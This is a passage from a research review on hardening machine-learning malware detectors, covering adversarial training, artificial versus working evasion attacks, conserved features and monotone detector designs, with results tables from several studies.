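In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) studied detectors that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. They found that varied training samples are not enough if they are generated without guidance from the detector. They used three attacks, which move pieces of code within the file, replace instructions with equivalent ones, or append bytes at the end. For each attack, they compared guided samples, which contained changes chosen to mislead the current detector, with unguided samples, which contained random changes of the same type.

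Before hardening, the code-moving attack succeeded 90% of the time. Training on random code movements reduced this only to 78%, whereas training on guided ones reduced it to 13%. For appended bytes, the success rate fell from 84% to 79% with random bytes and to 30% with guided ones. Training on random instruction replacements had no effect. These results support premise 2, because the random samples exposed the detector to the kinds of change an attacker could make without indicating which of those changes would fool it.

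Training on weak guided attacks also protected the detectors. Lucas and colleagues tested them against attackers that could make up to 200 passes over a file, looking for further changes. Training on code-moving attacks that stopped after one pass reduced the attackers' success rate from 90% to 30%. Training on three passes reduced it to 16%, and training on ten reduced it to 9%. Training on attacks that enlarged a file by 1% protected against 5% enlargements about as well as training on the larger ones did. Lucas and colleagues concluded that it matters more for training attacks to resemble the real attack than to be the most effective version of it.

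Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android detectors and found that the benefit also depends on the detector and its features. They measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked malware that a detector still catches. A neural network with Drebin's features, trained on a greedy attack of the same family as APG, gained 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack. It gained 0.3% against EvadeDroid, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. Training on one kind of artificial attack carried over to EvadeDroid much better, which is relevant to premise 3.

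This failure to carry over looks worse than the one McFadden and colleagues found, but they gave both attackers the same stock of fragments. The attacks in Bostani and colleagues' study can make different changes to an app, so the network may have failed against EvadeDroid partly because its training had not included some of those changes.

Robustness carried over from one attack to another more easily when detectors used far fewer features. A linear detector trained on EvadeDroid's attacks gained 31.7% robust accuracy against the greedy attack when it used a few hundred features, but only 0.5% with Drebin's features. Neural networks and decision trees that used the smaller set also became robust to both attacks after training on EvadeDroid's. Bostani and colleagues suggest that random exploration can cover a small feature space more fully than an attack that always follows the steepest slope.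 This fits the diversity explanation. It also suggests why more features help attackers, since the same number of training attacks then covers a smaller share of the possible attacks.

### Carrying over to a different kind of attack

The attackers that McFadden and colleagues compared differ only in how they choose among the same changes. Real attackers may use a different kind of change. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied this case with a Windows detector designed to adapt to drift. The detector converts each program into an image. Every month it retrains on 500 newly labelled samples and a fixed set of older ones, and learns to represent old and new programs similarly.

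The first of the two attacks, PGD, is an artificial attack that changes the image's pixels directly, with full knowledge of the detector. The second, MalGuise, changes the program's control flow without changing what the program does, and has access only to the detector's score. The table gives average attack success rates and the share of unaltered malware that each detector caught at false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

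| Attacks used in training | PGD, small changes | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, on old and new samples | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise, on new samples | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, on old and new samples | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on pixel changes protected the detector against pixel changes of the same size, but not against larger ones or attacks on the program itself. When the attacker could change each pixel four times as much, PGD's success rate rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training on MalGuise's attacks more than halved their success rate with almost no loss in ordinary detection, but PGD still succeeded every time.

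The improvement against MalGuise is encouraging, but the attack evaded even the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, with large differences from month to month. Its evasion rate against an ordinary detector that reads raw bytes was more than 90%. Li, Akil and Bertino think the image-based design already dampens small, local changes to a program. It is therefore unclear how much the same training would help a detector that MalGuise can easily evade.

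The last row of the table shows how adversarial training can go wrong. In this study, altered samples replaced the originals during hardening. That did little harm when the alterations were small pixel changes, or when MalGuise altered only the new malware. When MalGuise's versions replaced the older malware as well, the detector missed more than two thirds of ordinary malware. Li, Akil and Bertino attribute this to the altered older samples resembling neither ordinary malware nor the new samples. McFadden and colleagues, by contrast, added the attacks to the existing training data, and Lucas and colleagues filled half of every training batch with unaltered programs.

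A defender who expects several kinds of attack can train on all of them. Lucas and colleagues trained a detector on a mix of their three attacks, and it let through 14% of the code-moving attacks, 13% of the instruction replacements and 21% of the appended bytes. The first two rates were somewhat higher than after training on the matching attack alone, and the third was lower. Training on the mix also gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks. When malware was altered with a collection of other file changes absent from its training, the detector caught 49% of it, compared with 23% for the original detector.

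### The cost in accuracy and computing

In the first month after training, the seven Android detectors had an average F1 score of 80.4 on unattacked apps. Fifteen rounds of adversarial training on REPLICANT's attacks lowered the average to 74.8, and 15 rounds on APG's attacks lowered it to 77.3. Nearly all of the loss from training on REPLICANT's attacks came from the two linear detectors and the neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The other four detectors changed by less than two points. The hardened linear detector fell the most, from 78.7 to 60.8.

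The original linear detector shows the trade-off most clearly. Training on APG's attacks barely lowered its F1 score, from 81.7 to 80.7, but gave it no protection. Training on REPLICANT's attacks lowered the score to 73.7 and reduced both attackers' success rates to about 10%. A linear detector gives each feature the same weight in every app, so it can resist padding only by giving harmless features less influence everywhere. Bostani and colleagues likewise found that deep neural networks could usually learn to resist the attacks with little loss of accuracy, and they recommend these networks over linear detectors for adversarial training.

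On raw Windows programs, how much adversarial training reduced the detection of unaltered malware depended on the attack used. The original detector caught 96% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Training on code-moving attacks lowered this to about 95%, and training on attacks that append bytes lowered it to 90%. When Lucas and colleagues included attacks that appended larger amounts, the detection rate fell to 17%. The attacks also became more successful, because the detector separated malware from harmless software so poorly that only very high scores triggered an alarm.

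The inner part of the objective also makes the method slow. Each training step requires new attacks on the current detector, and attacks on real programs take far longer to produce than changes to a list of numbers. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through their training data with the original instruction-replacing attack would take about 31 years on a single process. They made the attack faster, limited how long it could run and spread the work over more than 140 processes, which brought a pass down to between one and ten days. A follow-up paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is devoted to the problem of slow training.

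For Android, Bostani and colleagues avoided rebuilding each app by calculating in advance how every available change affects the features. This cut the time per attack from more than 200 seconds to about one, but one pass through the data could still take 15 hours. A defender who has to repeat the training every month may have time for only short or simple attacks. Results for single-pass attacks suggest that this need not be a serious handicap.

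### Hardened detectors under drift

The usual remedy for drift is *active learning*, in which analysts regularly label the new samples likely to improve the detector most. McFadden and colleagues tested whether active learning and adversarial training can work together over three years. In their simulation, each detector received 400 labelled apps a month, chosen because its predictions for them were the least certain. The table gives averages over the whole period.

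| Method | F1 score | Success of fixed full-knowledge attacker | Success of fixed black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning only | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training only | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with new attacks each month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but hardly slowed the attackers. Up-to-date examples of real malware evidently could not replace examples of evasion, which directly supports premise 2, at least for detectors of ordinary design. Adversarial training stopped these attackers almost completely but barely helped with drift. When McFadden and colleagues applied ordinary updates to a hardened detector, it lost some of its robustness. They preserved the robustness by running one round of attacks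 on each month's new malware and including the results in the update.

The very low success rates in this test are for attackers that were not adaptive. They kept using policies learned in the original training period as the detectors changed. In the main experiment, a full-knowledge attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time against detectors hardened in the same way, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker here. The test shows that monthly attacks can stop ordinary updates from erasing old robustness, but not how the updated detectors would fare against an attacker who keeps learning.

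### When the attacker gains new capabilities

In all of the best results so far, the defender trained on the same kinds of change that the attacker later used. To see what happens when the attacker can also make changes the defender did not train on, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the code fragments. They first tested the detectors against attackers limited to that half, then gave the attackers the other half in steps of a tenth of the full set, without retraining the detectors.

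Against detectors hardened on its own attacks, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time with equal stocks and 91.3% with the full stock. Against detectors hardened on APG's attacks, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Training on REPLICANT's attacks rather than APG's therefore gave the defender an advantage of about 41 percentage points with equal stocks, but only about 5 with the full stock.

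The attacker added the new fragments with the same technique as the old ones, and both were pieces of code from harmless apps. Training on diverse attacks had made the detectors resist many combinations of the fragments in the defender's stock, but it hadn't given them a general ability to ignore harmless code added to malware. The same thing happened to the invented detector when the attacker found a map viewer.

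The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because REPLICANT had full access to the detectors and could learn how to use the additional fragments against them. An outsider with limited queries would probably do worse. But a real attacker can collect fragments from any harmless app, including apps released after the defender trained the detector, so it is reasonable to assume that the attacker has twice as many fragments as the defender.

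This strongly supports premise 1. It also makes the choice of capability set matter more than the choice among good attack strategies. With the full stock in training, the same method held REPLICANT to 9.9%, so the defender had lacked only the fragments, which the detectors could resist once they had seen them used.

The attacker used for training must therefore respond to the current detector, since the detector learns little from random changes, and it must explore widely enough that the detector cannot succeed by learning only a few kinds of attack. Most importantly, it must be able to make the changes that real attackers will make. It can be much weaker than real attackers, as the single-pass attacks on Windows programs showed, and it needs no prior knowledge of malware. REPLICANT's network learned only from feature lists and changes in a score. The specialist knowledge was in the stock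 of fragments and the tools that transplant them, which people had prepared beforehand.

Adversarial training cannot supply kinds of changes that its attack generator lacks. A defender can copy a new kind of change from captured malware instead of inventing it, then generate thousands of variants for the next round of training. Until that round is finished, the detector's measured robustness may be a very poor guide to how well it will perform against attackers who already use the new change.

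## Artificial attacks as substitutes for working ones

Working attacks are hard to make for training because the defender has to change real programs without breaking them. Artificial attacks exist only as numbers and avoid this difficulty, but according to premise 3 they cannot replace programs that run. If the premise is false, a defender could harden a detector without knowing how to build evasive malware.

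### What artificial attacks save and what they risk

On Android, Bostani and colleagues found that two artificial attacks took between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds per sample, while attacks that rebuilt real apps took more than 200 seconds. The artificial attacks were PGD, which repeatedly follows the slope of the detector's score, and JSMA, which changes the few features that most influence the classification. Anyone who can train a neural network can run either attack with only the detector and its feature lists. A problem-space attack such as that of McFadden and colleagues also needs pieces of real code whose effects on the features are known.

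A search for the evasion with the fewest feature changes can return one that is useless to an attacker. The invented detector from the first section flags scores above 0, and malware that sends premium messages and reads contacts scores 3. The search would delete "sends premium SMS", which lowers the score to 1, and add a game engine, which lowers it to −0.5. This version evades the detector but no longer sends premium messages. The working evasion from the first section needs three additions, so the search never returns it.

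Suppose the defender labels the two-change version malicious, and retraining raises the weight of "reads contacts" from 1 to 2. The detector now gives the artificial version 0.5 and flags it, although no such program can exist. By luck, it also flags the malware with the three additions, which scores 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. But the higher weight also causes a false alarm on the harmless address book with advertisements, which now scores 2 − 1 = 1. Malware that sends premium messages without reading contacts can still pass by adding an ad library and a settings screen, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

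### Mixed results from direct comparisons

Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested the premise directly. They hardened models with artificial attacks or with realistic ones, then measured how well each model withstood realistic attacks. The answer depended on the use case:

- *Text classification.* Artificial attacks gave only a limited improvement.
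- *Botnet detection*, which looks for the traffic of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. Artificial attacks hardened the model as well as realistic ones did.
- *Malware detection.* Models trained on artificial attacks were less robust than models trained on working ones.

To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues examined the models' internal representations, which are the numbers a model computes between its input and its answer. They compared the direction in which each attack moves a sample, how aggressively it does so, and which features it changes. By their account, an artificial attack can be useful even if it could not be carried out in practice, but it has to affect the model in the same kind of way as a realistic one.

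Bostani and colleagues found that the result can also change within Android malware detection. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy each kind of training added against two working attacks, and the F1 score on unattacked apps. The "compact" feature set has a few hundred features.

| Detector and training attack | Gain against greedy attack | Gain against EvadeDroid | F1 before → after |
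|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Drebin features: JSMA (artificial) | 59.3 | 48.4 | 88.9 → 89.0 |
| Same network: greedy attack (working) | 63.6 | 0.3 | 88.9 → 89.1 |
| Linear, Drebin features: PGD (artificial) | 46.1 | 49.0 | 86.1 → 72.6 |
| Same linear detector: greedy attack (working) | 9.7 | 0.6 | 86.1 → 85.1 |
| Neural network, compact features: JSMA (artificial) | 51.2 | 65.4 | 82.8 → 81.5 |
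| Same network: EvadeDroid (working) | 86.0 | 84.8 | 82.8 → 82.3 |

With Drebin's huge feature set, artificial attacks gave broader protection. In a further comparison, training on JSMA's attacks protected the neural network against EvadeDroid better than training on EvadeDroid's own attacks (50.9 points versus 17.7). With the compact features, the neural network did best when it trained on EvadeDroid's attacks, but the linear detector gained much more from PGD (65 to 77 points) than from either working attack (20 to 35 points). A defender also has to choose the right artificial attack. With Drebin's features, PGD helped the linear detector greatly, while JSMA added only 0.4 points.

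Training on impossible samples protected the linear detector but greatly lowered its F1 score, while training on working attacks left the F1 scores of all these detectors almost unchanged. Bostani and colleagues think that impossible samples make the two classes harder to tell apart and cause a detector to defend regions that no working attack can reach.

Bostani and colleagues also checked which features each attack altered. Robustness carried over to a later attack when that attack changed the same features that had been changed most often in training, which fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation. The smoothness of the decision boundary did not reliably predict robustness.

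The same idea explains why pixel training failed in the Windows study by Li, Akil and Bertino. PGD slightly changes every pixel of the image that represents a program, whereas rewriting part of the program's control flow changes only a few regions of the image.

### Features that an attacker has to keep

The search on the invented detector went wrong because it could delete the feature that made the app malicious. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues tried a simple correction, forbidding the artificial attack from changing *conserved* features. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would destroy the malicious function.

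The experiments used PDF files and four detectors. SL2013 and Hidost examine a file's structure, meaning the paths that link its objects. Two versions of PDFRate examine its content, such as keywords and file size. One version uses the actual values of these features, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

The main test was EvadeML, a working attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file. It uses only the detector's score, and it runs each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that the file is still malicious. To generate artificial attacks for training, a search changed one randomly chosen feature at a time to minimize the detector's score plus a penalty for the total change. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

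| Detector | No hardening | Artificial attacks | Artificial attacks, conserved features fixed | EvadeML's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, actual values | 2 | 100 | not defined | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Unrestricted artificial attacks were enough for the content-based detectors but left a large gap for the structural ones. Holding the conserved features fixed closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. It also reduced the damage to ordinary detection. Training on unrestricted attacks had made the detectors noticeably worse at the very low false-positive rates that a real product needs.

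Tong and colleagues find conserved features by experiment:

1. Delete each object of a malicious file in turn and run the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour remains, the file did not need the corresponding feature.
2. Replace each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless file and run the result again. If the malicious behaviour remains, discard the candidate.
3. Combine the results from many files. Drop a feature, along with those that depend on it, if the files that can do without it outnumber those that need it by at least three to one.

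This left 8 conserved features out of about 6,000 for SL2013, 7 out of about 1,000 for Hidost and 4 out of 135 for the simplified PDFRate. Most of these features concern scripts or the instructions that start them. Fixing only the JavaScript features, which an expert might have guessed were the important ones, worked perfectly for SL2013 but stopped only 53 of the 100 attacks for Hidost.

Standard statistical feature selection would not have found these features either. When Tong and colleagues used it to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. The method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. A missing author name, for instance, may be typical of malicious PDFs, but only because attackers don't bother to fill it in. Harmless files may also share a feature that the malware needs.

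In the invented detector, "sends premium SMS" would be conserved for this kind of malware. The artificial attack could then drop "reads contacts" and add harmless components, as a real attacker could. Raising the weight of "sends premium SMS" to 4 would catch every such version, since the lowest score would be 4 − 1 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is above 0. The address book would still pass, but harmless apps that send premium messages would cause more false alarms.

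Keeping only the conserved features would be a mistake. A version of SL2013 with just its eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware and flagged 4% of harmless files. Another attack exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extraction to hide the conserved features. A detector that relied on them alone then caught nothing, while the detector that kept all its features and trained with the conserved ones fixed still caught 98%.

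Training on working attacks gave narrower protection. Tong and colleagues also tested detectors against MalGAN, a neural network that learns which features to add to malware. In most cases it got every file past the detectors that had become robust to EvadeML, but none past those trained on artificial attacks with conserved features fixed. This comparison is less realistic than the others because Tong and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add the features, and did not build the altered files.

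This protection is probably broad because the restricted artificial attack may change anything the malware doesn't need, while EvadeML finds only what its one search strategy can reach. If the artificial attack's rules allow everything an attacker can do, and it can find no evasion, then by the theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues no working attack exists either. The search in this study was approximate and penalised large changes, so the detectors do not have that guarantee, but they came closer to it than detectors trained on a single working attack.

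Finding conserved features still requires live malware, a sandbox and some idea of which objects an attacker might delete or swap, but it does not involve using the detector or trying to evade it. The procedure analyzes how the malware works and yields a description of the attacker's limits that can replace many examples of attacks.

### Training on malware that has no file

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) generates points inside the detector's internal representation. The method is meant for the first days of a new malware campaign, when defenders may have only a handful of samples from which to start a search for working attacks.

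Rullo first argues that such a search can't be relied on. Let V(m) be the set of all versions of a malware sample m that keep its malicious function, and let E(m, D) be the members of V(m) that a detector D classifies as harmless. E(m, D) may be empty, in which case no search can succeed. Even when it isn't, no fixed number of steps is enough for every combination of malware, detector and search method. A defender therefore has no general guarantee of finding even one working attack by a deadline.

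The argument is sound, but its first half is not very worrying. If E(m, D) is empty, the detector already catches every working version of m, so there is no evasion of m to train against. The real problem is a search that misses existing evasions, and the proof includes no estimate of how often this happens.

Rullo's experiments applied eleven attack techniques to 285 samples of Windows malware, five from each of 57 families. The techniques produced 4,336 evasive versions, but 2,443 of these came from a single technique, and only three techniques averaged at least one per sample. One technique failed on 99% of samples. But a defender who ran all eleven, which took about 655 minutes per family, would have found an evasive version of all but 1.7% of the samples. Rullo did not check that the altered files still worked, so the number of working attacks may be lower.

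Phantomware avoids the search by starting from harmless programs. The detector, a neural network called MalConv, turns a program's raw bytes into 128 numbers, and its last layer classifies the program from them. Phantomware selects 1,000 harmless programs whose numbers are closest to the new family's and 1,000 from the outer edges of the harmless group. It then calculates a direction Δ from these programs towards the family and generates synthetic malware as

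m̃ = g + αΔ,

where g is the representation of one harmless program and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. Dimensions that separate the two groups cleanly count for more in Δ.

For example, suppose there are only two dimensions, the harmless programs average (0, 1) and the malware averages (4, 2). The difference is (4, 1). If both groups are equally spread out in both dimensions, the first dimension separates them four times as well. Phantomware gives the first dimension a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.25, so Δ = (4, 0.25). With α = 0.5, a harmless program at (0, 1) becomes synthetic malware at (2, 1.125), whether or not any real file has that representation.

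Finally, the method retrains the detector's last layer on 50 synthetic points labelled malicious and 2,000 real programs from the existing data. Choosing the harmless programs takes about six minutes, and generating the points takes almost no time.

To test the method, Rullo trained MalConv on five samples of one family and all the training malware from the other families, then tested it on the first family's ten newest samples. Repeating this for all 57 families gave 570 test samples. The original detector caught 510 of them and missed at least one sample in 23 families. Retraining with Phantomware for those 23 families raised the total to 558, recovering 48 of the 60 missed samples.

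The share of harmless programs that the detector flagged also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%. Lowering the original detector's threshold would also have caught more malware and raised more false alarms. Rullo did not compare the two detectors at the same false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better recognition of the new family and how much from flagging programs more readily.

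Training on the altered files from all eleven techniques gave results similar to Phantomware's, though Phantomware did better on five families and had a slightly lower false-positive rate on average. Using 500 synthetic points instead of 50 did not improve the results further. Rullo concludes that variety matters more than quantity, as McFadden and colleagues did for working attacks. In one family, training on five altered files from one technique raised detection from one sample in ten to all ten, while training on 49 from another raised it only to four.

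Phantomware also caught 1,886 of 1,961 evasive files, or 96%. These files had been made to fool the original MalConv, and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the retrained detector. The result shows that old evasions mostly stopped working, but it doesn't establish the protection against adaptive threats that Rullo describes.

The synthetic points are easy to produce only because most of the learning has already happened. Before Phantomware began, MalConv had trained on about 44,500 real malware samples on average, along with tens of thousands of harmless programs. That training produced the 128 numbers and made distances between them meaningful. The method also needs at least one real sample of the new family to calculate a direction. It therefore replaces generated attacks but still requires labelled malware and a detector trained on it.

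### When a substitute is enough

Premise 3 is false as a general rule. Training on artificial attacks worked as well as training on realistic ones in botnet detection, and it protected some Android and PDF detectors better than training on working attacks. Artificial attacks can replace working ones in training if they change the features that real attackers change, in the same direction and by at least as much, and preserve whatever the malware needs to do harm. These changes must include side effects, since a single piece of added code may alter many features. A flexible detector can tolerate some impossible samples, but a linear one is likely to lose accuracy on ordinary software.

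A defender can meet these conditions with a good description of the attacker's limits, without building evasive programs. If the description is simple enough, the defender may not need training attacks at all. For example, a monotone detector, whose malware score can never fall when features are added, has one such limit built into its form. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) develops this approach.

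Testing on artificial attacks cannot show whether the description behind them was right, because a detector can resist them and still be no safer against attacks that change the program itself. The Android competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) therefore scores detectors on feature-list attacks and on altered apps in separate tracks. A defender who trains only on artificial attacks still needs some working ones for testing, but someone else can supply them.

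## Detectors that resist a class of changes by design

The detectors in the adversarial training experiments mostly became robust only after training on attacks, which supports premise 2. Other detectors withstand a class of attacks without training on any. Their designers identify the changes an attacker can make and choose a type of detector that those changes cannot fool. Monotone detectors are the clearest case, because no additive attack can evade them.

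### Why added features cannot help the attacker

Write x ≤ x′ if every feature in the list x′ is at least as large as the same feature in x. A detector f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

An additive attack changes some 0s to 1s but no 1s to 0s, so the original list x and the altered list x′ always satisfy x ≤ x′. If the detector's score never falls when 0s become 1s, malware that scored above the threshold before the attack still does afterward.

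This proof covers every additive attack, even if the attacker knows all the weights and adds as much as they like. Side-effect features make attacks on real programs hard to plan, but they are also additions, so they cannot lower the score. The proof also covers code written after the detector was trained, whereas adversarially trained detectors lost most of their protection once the attacker's stock of fragments doubled.

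The simplest monotone detector is a weighted sum without negative weights. In the invented detector, which flags scores above 0, this means setting the weights of the ad library, the settings screen and the game engine to zero. The malware that sends premium messages and reads contacts then scores 3, whatever its author adds.

Harmless apps also lose the benefit of those features. A messaging app with premium SMS, an ad library and a settings screen used to score 0 and pass, but now it scores 2 and is flagged. Raising the threshold to 2.5 clears the app and still catches the malware at 3, but the detector then misses malware whose only listed feature is premium SMS, which scores 2. The original detector caught that malware unless its author had disguised it.

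No other choice of weights avoids this problem. The messaging app has every listed feature of the simpler malware and two more, so any monotone detector must give it at least as high a score. The defender therefore can't flag the malware without also flagging the app, unless the detector can use another suspicious feature that only the malware has.

The proof also requires features that the attacker's changes can never lower. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives a counterexample from EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs. EMBER records how often each byte value occurs in a program's readable text, as a share of the total. An attacker can lower a value's share just by adding text that doesn't contain it.

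The same paper tested monotone detectors that use such features by running eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples. With EMBER's features, a set of monotone decision trees resisted all eight attacks on 73.5% of samples, and a monotone neural network did so on 71.5%. The unrestricted versions did better, at 75% and 82%.

The researchers also hand-picked 40 features that are difficult to reduce automatically, such as the number of imported functions. No attack got past either monotone model using these features, but both models were much worse at ranking malware above harmless files. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the trees scored 76.2% and the network 69%, compared with 92.3% and 89.9% for the unrestricted versions. An unrestricted random forest with the same 40 features scored 94.6% and resisted all attacks on 98.5% of samples. The choice of features therefore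 provided most of the robustness in this test, though only the monotone models came with a proof.

### Sorting features by what an attacker can change

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a monotone detector for Windows programs from an existing detector's features. For each category of features, they asked whether an attacker could easily switch the features on, off, or both without risking damage to the malware. They dropped features that an attacker can freely switch in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, which an attacker can change by moving to another server. They kept all or part of eight of the thirteen categories.

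Incer and colleagues made some features usable by redefining them. Malware authors often use *packers*, tools that hide a program's contents, and the original detector had a separate feature for each packer. An attacker could turn off one of these features by switching to a different packer. Incer and colleagues replaced them with a single feature for the use of any packer, assuming that an attacker who needs a packer will not stop using one.

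A monotone detector can use evidence that a program is harmless, such as a digital signature, provided that attackers cannot fake it. An attacker can easily strip Microsoft's signature from a program but cannot easily obtain one for malware. The detector therefore treats a missing signature as suspicious, using a feature that equals 1 when a particular trusted signature is absent.

The data came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on submitted files, and included about 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. At five points in time, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware on average, with 0.9% false positives. The monotone detector caught 61.9%, with 1.0% false positives. They call this loss of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The monotone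 detector also had only about half as many features, and the study does not separate the effect of having fewer features from the effect of monotonicity.

The defender can recover most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging any program that either one flags. In one pairing, the monotone detector caught 56% of malware and the ordinary one 69%, and together they caught 73% with about 1% false positives. An ordinary detector alone caught 74% on the same data. An attacker limited to the permitted changes can evade the combination only with malware that the monotone detector misses, so the guarantee still covers 56% of the malware.

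Monotonicity does not protect against drift. The monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first and 44% in June 2014, when it also flagged 4.6% of harmless files. It needs retraining like any other detector, but each retrained version has the same guarantee without anyone having to generate new attacks.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the same principle to behavioural analysis. The detector reads a log of what a program does, and each new line can raise the probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. An attacker therefore cannot reduce the score by adding harmless activity, and the detector can raise an alarm as soon as the score crosses the threshold, since later activity cannot bring it back down. Microsoft, which credits Incer and colleagues with proposing monotone models for malware detection,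 notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade one.

### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, an Android detector, to reduce the loss in accuracy. They started from DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network that uses Drebin's features. Its first layer turns each feature into a list of 200 numbers and adds the lists together. Each of the 200 totals is a *channel*, and during training some channels come to indicate malware and others harmless software.

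A version of the invented detector with two channels shows how summing helps an attacker.

| Feature | Suspicious channel | Harmless channel |
|---|---|---|
| Sends premium SMS | 2 | 0 |
| Reads contacts | 1 | 0 |
| Contains an ad library | −1 | 1 |
| Has a settings screen | −1 | 1 |
| Contains a game engine | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The original malware has a total of 3 in the suspicious channel and 0 in the harmless one. After its author adds the three harmless components, the totals are −0.5 and 3.5, so the additions have cancelled the evidence in the suspicious channel. When Herzog and colleagues attacked DeepDrebin, the share of active suspicious channels fell from 28% to 13%, and the share of active harmless ones rose from 18% to 29%.

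MalSets instead sets each channel to the largest value that any single feature contributes. The original malware has channel values of 2 and 0, and the padded version has 2 and 1.5. Adding features cannot lower the suspicious channel below 2, because the premium SMS feature is still there.

The attacker can still raise the harmless channel. If the final layer computes the score as the suspicious channel minus twice the harmless one, the padded malware's score falls from 2 to 2 − 3 = −1 and it passes. The final layer must therefore also be monotone, with no negative weights. In the example, the harmless channel would get a weight of zero and the score would stay at 2.

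The earlier layers, which process each feature separately, may still have negative weights. In a standard neural network that adds features together, all weights must be non-negative to give the same guarantee.

MalSets can also use features that were unknown when it was trained. Detectors that use Drebin's features usually keep a fixed list of about 10,000 text strings and ignore the rest. In this study, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not occur in the training year. MalSets uses a general language model component to turn any string into numbers, so a new web address or component name can still count as evidence.

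This matters particularly for a monotone detector, which cannot distinguish malware from a harmless app that has all the same visible features and more. Herzog and colleagues found that this kind of conflict affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 strings, 14% when it uses 100,000, and 3% when it uses all of them.

They tested each design choice on about 225,000 apps from Google Play, training on apps from 2021 and testing on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Active learning again supplied labels for 400 uncertain apps a month. The attackers could add up to 100 code fragments to an app. In the table, the random attacker picks at random from fragments that change the detector's input features, and APG is the greedy attack with full knowledge of the detector.

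| Combining features | Strings seen | Restriction on weights | F1, no attack | Random attacker | APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (DeepDrebin) | 10,000 | None | 37.5 | 76.8% | 100% |
| Sum, new network | 10,000 | None | 40.9 | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 10,000 | None | 45.7 | 77.4% | 99.5% |
| Maximum | All | None | 48.1 | 54.1% | 96.5% |
| Sum (DeepDrebin) | 10,000 | Output layer only | 17.5 | 70.2% | 100% |
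| Sum (DeepDrebin) | 10,000 | All layers | 13.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum | 10,000 | Final layer | 36.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Sum, new network | All | Final layer | 36.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum (MalSets) | All | Final layer | 38.4 | 0% | 0% |

Taking the maximum improved ordinary detection but did little to stop APG. Adding the monotone final layer reduced every attacker's success rate to zero. This held even with summing, because the new network gives each feature only non-negative numbers, which can't cancel out when added. With the monotone layer, taking the maximum raised F1 by about two points.

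MalSets scores 9.7 points lower on F1 than the same network without the restriction, a drop of about a fifth. It still scores slightly higher than the original DeepDrebin, which has no protection. Restricting DeepDrebin itself lowered its F1 by nearly two thirds.

### The price compared with learning from attacks

Herzog and colleagues compared MalSets with twelve earlier detectors under five attacks. Two attacks chose fragments at random, one with knowledge of the detector's features and one without. EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero could query the detector, and APG had full access to it. Average success rates against the non-monotone detectors ranged from 61% for AdvDroidZero to 96% for APG. None of the five attacks succeeded against any monotone detector.

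Those zeros add little to the proof, because all five attackers could only add features and a single success would have meant a programming error. The more informative test was of detectors that learn from attacks. APG altered all the malware, and the altered apps could be among the 400 labeled for the detector each month. A more cautious version of the attacker kept altering each app until the detector misclassified it with enough confidence that it would probably not request a label.

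| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, APG | F1, cautious APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (DRMD) | 43.6 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
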